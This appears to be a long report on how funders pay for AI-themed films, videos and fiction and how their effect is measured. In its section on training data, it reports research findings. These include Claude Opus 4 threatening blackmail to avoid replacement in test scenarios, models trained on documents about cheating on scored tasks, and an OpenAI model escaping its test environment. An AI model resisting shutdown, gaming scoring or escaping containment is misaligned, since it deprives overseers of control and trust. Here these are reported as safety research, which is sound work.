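The nonprofit's primary fund supports films about people and animals and also offers development grants of $15,000, according to *Applications now open for USD8K and USD15K documentary film*. The nonprofit planned to add production grants to that fund in late 2026 but announced no such plan for its AI fund. An AI filmmaker who finishes the research must look elsewhere for the hundreds of thousands of dollars that a feature can cost. The first novelist funded by the Long-Term Future Fund was in a similar position, though documentary makers have more places to apply.

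The small grants let a funder try many ideas and drop the weak ones before anyone hires a crew. The $1.6 million that *Making God* has raised would pay for 200 of these grants. Before opening the two funds, the nonprofit gave a total of $72,000 to nine filmmakers in a pilot round. It planned to notify the spring applicants in April 2026, but it doesn't appear to have announced which AI projects it chose or who finances the fund.

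The filmmakers keep creative control. The fund requires independent production, and grantees join monthly online sessions and hand in creative and financial material at the end. The brief covers AI governance, safety, accountability and the effects of technology on work, so a story about warehouse robots could qualify without mentioning extinction.

### Paying creators to return to the subject

FLI is especially eager to use its Digital Media Accelerator to fund creators who have a following and will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a series of YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter on new safety research, and an education channel that makes a short series about advanced AI and jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, less than the cost of *Making God*.

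A documentary's viewers hear its argument once, from a stranger, and may have forgotten it a month later, whereas subscribers to a channel hear about AI week after week from a presenter they already like. The presenter can also correct mistakes and respond to news. One interviewee for *The AI Doc* predicted that the film would be out of date before it came out. *Making God* has the same problem, since its first interviews will be well over a year old when it appears. FLI can also stop paying a creator whose first few videos fail, whereas a funder who abandons a documentary halfway gets nothing.

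However, a newcomer who watches short videos may never see the whole case for existential risk. A long film can present it in order. A successful film also gives journalists and politicians something to discuss, which a series of short videos seldom does.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) requires creators to disclose its support in a way that suits their platform, which lets viewers take its interests into account. This disclosure is more important because FLI doesn't list the funded creators on the accelerator's page. FLI doesn't claim a right to approve scripts on that page, but creators can read its list of priority topics, and those who hope for another grant have a reason to please it. They have more reason to do so than a filmmaker who has already received all the money for a single work.

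The Frame Fellowship supports creators rather than particular works. According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, its founders wanted to find successors to Robert Miles and chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for the first programme, which ran from January to March 2026.

Fellows also learned how to attract viewers. At the closing event, Drew Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title could easily mistake the result of an artificial test for an actual event. Creators have an incentive to use alarming titles whoever pays them, and a funder who rewards reach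 strengthens that incentive.

One fellow, Janet Oganah, is a Kenyan-born creator who posts on TikTok as JatGPT. About 70% of her audience are women, and she has followers in East Africa and the African diaspora who might not otherwise hear from people in AI safety. Her followers are much closer to the audience funders say they want than the attendees of an effective altruism conference in Berlin are. But Oganah mostly talks about AI and jobs, and Frame's content quota let her keep doing so.

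## Funders who pay for stories of well-behaved AI

Google, the XPRIZE Foundation and a blogger's grant programme have paid for fiction in which AI turns out well. One argument for doing so is that frightening stories turn the public against useful technology. The other is that AI systems learn partly from what people write about AI, so stories of treacherous machines may help to produce real ones.

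### The Future Vision XPRIZE

In March 2026 Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, announced a $3.5 million contest for "optimistic sci-fi". The foundation runs large prize competitions on subjects from space travel to healthy ageing. Diamandis was tired of the doomsday scenarios in films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, according to *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that people who see only bleak futures have no reason to want to live in them. His model was *Star Trek*, in which people and machines work together.

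In *Future Vision XPRIZE*, the innovation speaker Kelley (2026) explained that entrants submitted a trailer of up to three minutes and an outline of up to twelve pages for a hopeful film. They could use cameras, animation, AI or a mixture, though Diamandis didn't want films written and made by AI without a person in charge. The stories could include real danger as long as people found a way through it or believed they could. Asking for a sample instead of a finished film kept the losing entrants' costs down and left most of the money for making the winning film.

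The contest drew more than 2,500 entries. Google, XPRIZE and the talent company Range Media Partners chose 50 of them, and five finalists competed in Los Angeles on 25 September. The winner was *The Gifted*, an AI-made trailer by a filmmaker who goes by Jeff Synthesized. He received $100,000 to develop the screenplay, $50,000 for winning a public vote and a $2.5 million investment in the feature film, according to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026). The four runners-up got $100,000 each.

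The $2.5 million is an equity investment, so whoever provides it may recover some of it if the film makes money. The other awards total $550,000, or about $220 per entry, compared with about $390 per entry that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid in 2024. Only one entrant in 500 reached the final, whereas one in 30 won money from FLI. But FLI has never offered a winner anything close to a feature film's budget.

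In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary, and the AI he creates starts to affect the world in unexpected ways. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, describes something that emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone there.

Told in a darker tone, this story could open a film about losing control of AI. A child has made a system he doesn't understand, and it has spread through networks and begun to influence people who may not know it exists. The story is hopeful because the AI has inherited the mother's kindness along with her words, but alignment researchers would ask how the boy could know that it had.

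Google and Range had already worked together on hopeful films through AI on Screen, a programme they started in 2025 to commission short films about people's relationship with AI. One of the first, *Sweetwater*, also brings back a dead mother, as a hologram that her son finds in his childhood home. These commissions work much like grants. The XPRIZE took entries from 2,500 strangers, but Google still helped choose the 50 whose work went forward.

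### What the backers stand to gain

Google sells AI, so it gains if the public welcomes the technology. ARK Invest, whose chief executive Cathie Wood sponsored the prize, invests in technology companies. The final took place at an event run by Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots. The event's listed supporters also include the software company Salesforce and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz. Their support covered the whole event, including a second competition, so it is unclear how much went to the films. Google and Salesforce each had an executive on the film jury.

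Funders of cautionary stories also have a stake, though it is in a campaign rather than a product. These stakes affect which films get made, even though they don't make a film's message wrong. Google has little reason to finance a persuasive case for stopping AI development, and FLI has little reason to finance one for speeding it up.

### Do frightening films put people off technology?

Moonshots calls the usual stories of ruined futures a damaging failure of imagination, because the future "almost always arrives first as a story". Its examples are the submarine, the video call and the trip to the moon, which all appeared in fiction before they became real. Like Oliver Habryka's list of influential novels, these are successes picked in hindsight. Writers also described many machines that nobody built, and engineers might have built submarines even if Jules Verne had never written about them.

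The claim that gloomy films cause public fear is also weak. Quiroz-Gutierrez linked the growing anxiety about AI to events in the news, such as the layoffs of 4,000 people at the payments company Block, whose chief executive credited AI tools. The first *Terminator* came out in 1984, yet people in the Seismic Foundation's research still worried more about jobs than about extinction. If films had shaped those worries, extinction should have ranked higher. A film about a boy and his mother, however moving, won't reassure somebody who expects to lose a job.

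Still, the argument has some force against stories that make all AI look dangerous. A viewer who comes to distrust every computer may reject a useful medical test as well as a superintelligence. FLI made a similar point when it backed hopeful contests in 2022. The best reply is that a warning can specify which systems are dangerous, as FLI asked its entrants to do in 2025. Kelley, who promoted the XPRIZE, accepts that cautionary tales help people navigate risk, and says only that builders also need something to aim for.

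The two sides mainly disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, and more evidence about how audiences react to films can't settle that. A film that delays superintelligence is very valuable if the technology would probably kill people, but it deprives them of cures and wealth if the technology would probably be safe.

### How a story might shape a machine

Audiences know that *Terminator* is a warning. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might learn from it how an AI behaves. The alignment researcher Alex Turner set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025). The mechanism has four steps:

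1. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes science fiction and essays about AI risk. This is called pretraining.
2. To predict what a character will do, the model has to learn how characters of that kind usually behave. From text about AI, it learns what to expect of an AI.
3. The developer then trains the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant, by rewarding good behaviour in a range of situations. This is called post-training.
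4. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. If the AI characters there usually betray people, betrayal becomes a likely next step.

Suppose an AI assistant is sorting a company's emails and learns from one that engineers will shut it down tonight. In a novel, that email would set up a conflict. If the model continues the scene the way a novelist would, it may resist the shutdown, even if its training never rewarded it for surviving.

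Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that AI models could become treacherous by training on text about treacherous AI. People also call it "hyperstition", a word for ideas that make themselves true. If this happens, funders of cautionary fiction could be contributing to the problem, because they put such stories online and encourage other people to share them. So could researchers, whose essays describe AI deception in more detail than most films do.

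The AI Futures Project, known for a detailed scenario in which AI takes over, answered critics who called such writing dangerous. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that post-training has far more influence on a model's behavior than pretraining. Anthropic's model Claude doesn't behave like the Terminator, and it shows more interest in animal welfare than most of the people whose writing it learned from. The group also expected developers to put a growing share of their computing into training models on hard problems, which might teach them to seek power regardless of the fiction they learned from.

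The group discussed an experiment in which Anthropic trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks by exploiting flaws in how they are scored, and another version on invented documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more, but ordinary post-training removed most of the difference.

One reader thought this too dismissive, because a model might still revert to characters from pretraining in situations that post-training had missed. This is the fourth step above, and Anthropic later explained a real failure in much the same way.

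### Five thousand novels for $5,000

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, ended it with a suggestion he meant as a joke. If stories about badly behaved AI make AI behave badly, then stories about well-behaved AI should make it behave well, and somebody could solve the alignment problem by writing enough of them.

Aaron Silverbook and his co-founder at Hyperstition AI, a publisher of AI-written fiction, took him up on it and offered to produce several thousand book-length stories in which AI behaves well. In October 2025 Alexander gave them $5,000 for computing through ACX Grants, his blog's grant programme, which funded 42 of 654 applicants that year. He wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he was paying "on the off chance that this helps". He hadn't yet worked out how to get the books into any model's training data.

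Aaron Silverbook delivered 5,000 novels, which he announced in *Silicon Morality Plays* and which cost the grant programme a dollar each. That is far less than the Long-Term Future Fund paid its novelists, but they were writing for people. Silverbook's novels were meant mainly for AI to read, so they didn't need to be as entertaining.

Silverbook gave the AI plots to work from, because the models he tried were bad at knowing when to end a story. Readers of Alexander's blog suggested about 200 plots, but most lacked a clear beginning, middle and end. So he took about 2,000 outlines from popular out-of-copyright books and 3,000 from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries, and added three random storytelling conventions to each. In one result, Huckleberry Finn travels with a helpful AI companion that never turns evil.

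In an earlier update, *Hyperstition progress report*, Silverbook described the aim as dilution, meaning that good stories would outnumber the bad ones but not replace them. In *Machining Friction*, rhorst wrote that anyone can download the novels for training, and guessed that they were "mind-numbingly dull" but noted that dullness doesn't matter for this purpose.

Next, Silverbook agreed to produce about a billion tokens of stories for Geodesic Research, a British group that studies AI safety. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The stories are about a kind of guardian angel that loves humanity and sticks to its principles under pressure. The angel's name is a symbol that appears nowhere else in the training data, so that researchers can tell a model it is this being and see whether it behaves accordingly. Silverbook wrote that he didn't really expect it to work, but that it was cheap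 enough to try.

### Training a model on good and bad AI

Geodesic was able to test the idea properly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models were small by commercial standards, but the team could control all of their training data, which nobody can do with a finished product.

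One model was trained on ordinary web text, and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI and of evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000 filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, an AI faced a high-stakes choice and did something harmful, and in the other it did the right thing. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

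The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible answers. One question asked whether the assistant would make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. About two thirds of the questions matched situations in the added documents. The rest came from textbooks and tested whether the models applied what they had learned to situations the documents didn't cover.

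| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These results support the argument that text about AI affects how a model behaves. But bad examples had a much smaller effect than good ones. Several billion tokens about harmful AI raised harmful choices by only six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others.

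The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about harmful AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on many examples of it. However, adding documents about harmful AI only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in harmful answers.

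The experiment tested whether models could choose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The team could afford to train only one model on each mixture, and left out several kinds of post-training that leading companies use.

The researchers also tested 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a friendly AI. These were almost certainly Silverbook's, since the team uses the same Huckleberry Finn example and thanks him for providing stories. The rewritten books helped far less than the documents about specific high-stakes choices, although they contained more text than the set the team compared them with. Stories about the guardian angel also did worse than those documents, though telling the model that it was the angel gave better results than ordinary web text.

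The team suggests that the novels did little because most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and a companion on a raft rarely has to decide whether to deceive its makers. The successful documents may also have had an advantage because they closely resembled the test questions. Alexander's $5,000 still bought a useful result. He and Silverbook both doubted that the novels would work, and within months they had a test that showed little benefit.

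### Anthropic's stories about Claude

Anthropic has had more success with fiction. In 2025 its researchers placed models in a fictional company, where the models learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 made the threat in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blamed a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, so it had little practice at behaving well while acting on its own with tools. They think the model took the emails for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this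 explanation.

They then had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to other training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on hopeful stories, reduced blackmail from 65% of trials to 19%.

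Anthropic's stories may have worked better than Silverbook's because they described the AI's reasoning and feelings as it made a decision, while the AI companions in his were often minor characters. It may also have helped that Anthropic used larger models and trained them on the stories after pretraining, when a small amount of text can have more effect. But conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas were more efficient than fiction. Three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice on scenarios like the test.

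Anthropic went further in public, posting on social media that it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to survive. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that the experiments don't establish this. Good stories could fix a fault that bad stories didn't create, just as aspirin cures headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. The model might have copied blackmailers from stories about people, or picked up a weak drive for power in post-training. Defenders replied in the comments that the success of the stories shows pretraining has a real influence, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible, even if unproven.

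The essay also points out that the explanation is convenient for an AI company because it moves some of the blame to novelists and critics, who didn't choose to train a machine on their work. If a company knew that *Terminator* made its models dangerous and trained on it anyway, the company would be responsible.

Stories about people can affect a model too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on 6,000 stories about human characters and found that the AI assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. In one case, the stories showed an attitude only through characters' body language, and the assistant expressed it by stating a choice. This makes *The Gifted* slightly more plausible, since an AI trained on a kind woman's diary might pick up some of her kindness. It also means that removing every evil robot from the training data would still leave many human characters who set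 a bad example.

### Could a few prize-winning stories matter?

None of these experiments tested a handful of stories, but their numbers give a sense of scale. The longest entries in the AI Fables contest were about 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens. If funders paid for 500 stories of that length about treacherous AI, and all of them ended up in a model's training data, they would add about 4 million tokens. Tice and colleagues removed about 46.5 billion tokens when they filtered AI discussion out of their 500-billion-token collection, so the new stories would amount to less than 0.01% of the text removed.

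The team added 5.5 billion tokens about harmful AI and saw an increase of six percentage points. If the effect were proportional, 4 million tokens would add about 0.004 points. It may not be, and the increase disappeared on questions that the documents didn't cover. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the effect would be less than half a point. The AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion, calling anything it wrote "a drop in the ocean".

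A very famous story could have more influence, because thousands of people would summarise, quote and argue about it online. A story about a real, named model might also matter more than one about AI in general, since a later model could identify with the character. The AI Futures Project reports that one expert it consulted had this concern. Contest organisers could easily address it by asking writers to make up names for their AI systems.

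The quantities are different when a company deliberately trains on stories. Anthropic's 14 million tokens equal about 1,750 stories of 8,000 tokens each, which a large contest could conceivably collect. But no company would choose to train its assistant on stories about treachery, and one that wants hopeful stories can have a model write thousands of them. The experiments therefore give funders little reason to stop paying people for cautionary stories or to pay them for hopeful ones.

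In many of the documents that worked best, the AI considers doing something harmful, explains why it would be wrong and decides against it. A writer who is still worried can include a character like that in a cautionary story, alongside the villain.

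## Who watched, and what is known about the effect

Geodesic Research could train copies of a language model that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on, then compare how they behaved. The nearest equivalent for people is to show a film to one random group and something else to another, then ask both groups the same questions. Nobody appears to have done this with any of the novels, films, games or contest entries that funders have paid for. Funders have mostly counted viewers instead, and a few people have tried to estimate the value of each viewer.

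### Viewer-minutes per dollar

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, and Austin Chen, who works at Manifund, proposed a unit for comparing videos about AI safety. They admired global health charities for publishing what each dollar achieves, and complained that AI safety funders hardly ever do. They started with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to get.

A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person. To allow for the fact that some minutes are more useful than others, they multiply by three weights:

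views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × fit

Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

| Weight | What it measures | Reference point | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much the average viewer can affect the world | 1 is a person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100 |
| Fidelity | How well a minute conveys an important idea | 1 is a minute of an average Robert Miles video | 0.01 to 10 |
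| Fit | How close the message is to the one the funder most wants to spread | 1 is exactly that message and −1 is its opposite | −1 to 1 |

The weight for fit depends on the values of whoever calculates it. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause and might give −1 to one calling for development to go as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Google could therefore disagree about whether a film did any good even if they agreed on how many people watched it.

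Abramovitch counted creators' unpaid time as a cost, so that a channel would not look cheap just because its maker was not yet drawing a salary. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs.

By this method, a good AI safety channel produces about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (2.5 to 5 hours) per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earn money, Drew Spartz's AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations, which adapted *The King and the Golem*, ranked eighth despite its large audience, mainly because it had spent about $4.4 million.

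For comparison, a dollar would buy about 10 minutes of viewing if the funder paid people the world's average wage to watch, or about 8 minutes of advertising on YouTube. Unlike the channels' figures, these two are not weighted for quality, and every channel scored at least 2 for its audience. But weights of that size explain only part of the gap, and the advertising figure leaves out the cost of making something to advertise.

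Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* soon used the numbers to promote a paid three-month programme for 20 newcomers, promising "two hours of attention per dollar". That figure is an average for established channels, and newcomers may do much worse. A reader of the original analysis pointed out that judging AI safety videos in general would also require counting the channels that collapsed or never found an audience.

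### Disputed figures

Creators soon found mistakes in the analysis. Michaël Trazzi, who also posts clips about AI on TikTok, said it had understated the time people spent watching his TikTok clips by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. He thought the clips had produced 389 minutes of viewing per dollar, not 18. Abramovitch was willing to correct the data but insisted on counting 13 weeks of work at $2,000 a week, including the weeks before Trazzi had a grant. With the corrected viewing time and Abramovitch's costs, the figure is 160 minutes per dollar.

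The estimate for Robert Miles was even less accurate. Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, and that the total left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. His figures give 400 to 480 viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include ten years of Miles's time. If that time is counted as a cost, Miles's figures give 120 to 145 viewer-minutes per dollar, about four times the original estimate.

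The weights are harder to correct because there is no record to check them against. Abramovitch watched many of the videos and asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations's audience a weight of 4. But he met most of the 50 at a San Francisco workspace and a regular social evening, and he admitted that this favoured people close to AI safety. Such a survey can identify videos that brought people into the field, but not those that informed people with no connection to it.

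Trazzi suspected that people mentioned Miles because he was the first AI safety YouTuber and shows his face. He also objected to the combined weight of 0.2 given to his own long videos, and calculated 2.7 instead. Creators are likely to think well of their own work, but a thirteenfold disagreement about one channel is larger than most of the differences the method is meant to measure.

Chen said he was more confident in the ranking than in what one unit was worth, but the ranking also depends on the choice of unit. When the reader Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok account came first by a factor of six. Liron Shapira, whose show *Doom Debates* ranked low in every version, argued that the method penalises young projects that may grow. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would predict high growth.

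### The sum for Writing Doom

The reader William Kiely asked how Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* would score and made a first calculation without the quality weights. The film then had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of its 27 minutes, those views came to 4.56 million viewer-minutes, or 228 per dollar of the $20,000 grand prize. With the later count of 1.2 million views, the same calculation gives 540 viewer-minutes per dollar.

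| Views | Share watched | Cost counted | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 507,000 | One third | $20,000 prize | 4.56 million | 228 |
| 1.2 million | One third | $20,000 prize | 10.8 million | 540 |
| 1.2 million | 12% | $20,000 prize | 3.9 million | 194 |
| 1.2 million | One half | $20,000 prize | 16.2 million | 810 |
| 1.2 million | One third | $65,000 in expenses and labour (invented figure) | 10.8 million | 166 |
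| 1.2 million | One third | $70,000, all six prizes | 10.8 million | 154 |

A third is a reasonable guess for how much of the running time people watched. People watch only 12% of the length of Trazzi's most popular podcasts, but 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reported 29% and 35% for two long videos about AI that it released in 2025.

The cost is less certain, because the prize probably didn't cover much of Shepherd's labour. If she spent $15,000 and worked on it for six months, valued at $100,000 a year (the rate Abramovitch used for Spartz), the total would be $65,000 and the result 166 minutes per dollar. On these assumptions, FLI's cost per minute was low largely because Shepherd worked for little pay.

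FLI also had to pay for the rest of the contest to get this film. Dividing by all $70,000 in prizes gives 154 viewer-minutes per dollar. That figure is somewhat too low, because it counts the other five winners' prizes but none of their viewers. For the whole contest to reach 540 viewer-minutes per dollar, those five would have needed 27 million viewer-minutes between them, two and a half times as many as *Writing Doom* had. The $70,000 also leaves out FLI's staff and the unpaid work of more than 160 losing entrants.

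Judging a contest by its best-known winner therefore makes it look better than it was, because people don't usually calculate viewer-minutes for projects that failed. By the same method, Trazzi's documentary about the California safety bill got about one viewer-minute per dollar on YouTube, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000 game has so far got none. A funder planning another contest has to average over results like these. If *Making God* runs for 90 minutes, about 2.7 million people would have to watch all of it for its $1.6 million budget to match even the 154 viewer-minutes per dollar.

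Quality weights would widen the range further. Weights of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.75 for fit would turn the 540 into 810, while weights of 2, 0.3 and 0.5 would turn it into 162. Kiely thought short films like this one probably persuade the public better, minute for minute, than ordinary AI safety videos, but he didn't expect it to produce researchers. A funder who wants researchers should use a lower weight than one who wants voters. All these figures assume the film wouldn't exist without the contest. If there was an even chance Shepherd would have made it anyway, they should be halved.

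### Watching, learning and acting

One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Nets matter because they prevent malaria, which the charity can check. Viewer-minutes also matter only if they lead to something else, but the analysis didn't say what. In reply to a similar point, Abramovitch said a funder really wants to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He regards minutes as an imperfect stand-in for these.

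Dickens doubted that minutes watched were even a good stand-in for influence, because the hundredth minute somebody watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and said he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute. In support of Abramovitch, Spartz said that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video, so they evidently think short clips have little influence. But advertisers are judging whether a viewer will buy something, which may be a poor guide to whether the viewer will understand deceptive alignment.

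Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, objected that YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds, and proposed putting questions inside the video. In his own workshops on AI, the share of participants who ranked the AI revolution alongside the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40% by the end. He had no comparison group, and people may give the answer they think the presenter wants. Still, his idea would suit the games that won three of FLI's five grand prizes in 2025, since a game can easily record players' choices at the start and end.

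Trazzi argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that funders should count the actions viewers take. His best example was a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives about AI, using a tool made by ControlAI. He credited it with more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video that ControlAI made with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, from what he had heard, led to far fewer emails. Trazzi thought the Siliconversations video did better because it was almost entirely about sending the email.

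This is better evidence of an effect than any view count, because few people would have opened the tool that week without a prompt. But the effect it shows is small. Writing an email with the tool takes 17 seconds, according to the video's title, and a legislator's office may spend about as little time on it. Some viewers may also have sent more than one email.

Trazzi proposed counting successful calls to action per view instead of minutes, but admitted that this might be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. His formula would also give almost no credit to a story that doesn't ask its audience to do anything, yet he strongly recommended *Writing Doom* to funders because of its originality. He thought someone who had already watched several videos about the same takeover scenario would learn more from Shepherd's film than from another of those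 videos. That is plausible, but it relies on intuition about what changes people's minds, which the formula was supposed to measure.

80,000 Hours was more open than most about how little is known, and said it had no good data on who was watching its videos or whether they changed viewers' behaviour. Its first long video about AI had 8.9 million views and cost about 11 cents per hour watched, counting staff time. *Writing Doom* also cost about 11 cents per hour watched, if the prize is taken as its cost. But 80,000 Hours thought an hour of video was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less attentive and less likely to be the people it wants to reach. The equivalent of an hour's reading therefore costs between 33 cents and $33. 80,000 Hours considered even $33 acceptable by the standards of its other programmes.

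### Experiments on warnings about AI

The largest controlled study of warnings about AI used news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

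This result is good news for funders of cautionary stories in one respect, because critics have long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. It also shows that a very short message can change opinion, at least for the duration of a survey. But it is not evidence that a story changes opinion more than a headline does, and a headline costs almost nothing to produce.

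*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The talk lasted about an hour, and the moderator put counterarguments to Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

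| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern supports what funders say about reaching newcomers, and it counts against spending much on works that mostly circulate on effective altruist forums. But the group that knew only a little had 15 members, all of whom had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The study had no comparison group. Its second survey came immediately after the hour-long talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

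The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, has surveyed people before and after they see an article or video. Its founder reported that on average 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept their new view. He applied that rate to readership figures based largely on circulation, which he said might be too high, and estimated that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people. People who read an article for a survey are also likely to pay more attention than ordinary readers.

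Campaigners have tested which warnings people like. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most effective order began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to a recent case of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. *Making God* was planned to follow a similar route, from unemployment to larger dangers. However, dial tests record people's reactions while they hear a message, not whether they remember it later.

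### What is known about stories

There is less research on fiction about AI. Two political scientists, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, tested whether science fiction affects attitudes to a ban on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". They write on Good Authority that many people had assumed science fiction about killer robots helps campaigners, but hardly anyone had checked. In their data, people who had seen more of it had more reservations about robotic weapons. The films may have worried them, or people who worry about robots may like watching films about them.

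Research on stories about other subjects is more extensive and moderately encouraging. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, reviews earlier work in which researchers combined the results of many experiments and found that stories tend to move people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the views in the story. Results vary a good deal between studies, and in some the story had no effect or pushed people the other way.

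Comparing a story with a plain explanation of the same point is more useful to a funder, but the evidence on that comparison is weaker. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reviews attempts to correct misinformation with stories and calls the results inconclusive. Studies that found a benefit often compared the story with no correction, so any correction might have worked just as well. Studies that found no benefit tended to use short testimonials, which give readers little chance to become absorbed.

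The usual theory of why stories persuade is that a reader who is absorbed in a story and identifies with its characters is less able, and less inclined, to think of objections. That would help sound and unsound arguments equally. *Stories in Action* describes an experiment in which people read a story about a kidnapping that contained factual claims, some of them false. The false claims weakened people's belief in the truth, while the true claims made no measurable difference, perhaps because most readers already accepted them. People asked two weeks later held the changed beliefs with more certainty than those asked straight after reading. A story's effect, including any false beliefs it creates, can therefore last at least two weeks. This makes it harder to defend FLI's decision to drop scientific accuracy from its criteria in 2025.

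Readers resist when they notice that someone is trying to influence them. *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* describes a Dutch experiment in which people read one of two stories about nuclear power and then decided how much to contribute to a public good. It reports that average contributions rose by similar amounts with either story. But among readers of one story, those who found its main character manipulative gave less. A contest that asks writers to spread the ideas in a particular essay runs some risk of producing characters like that.

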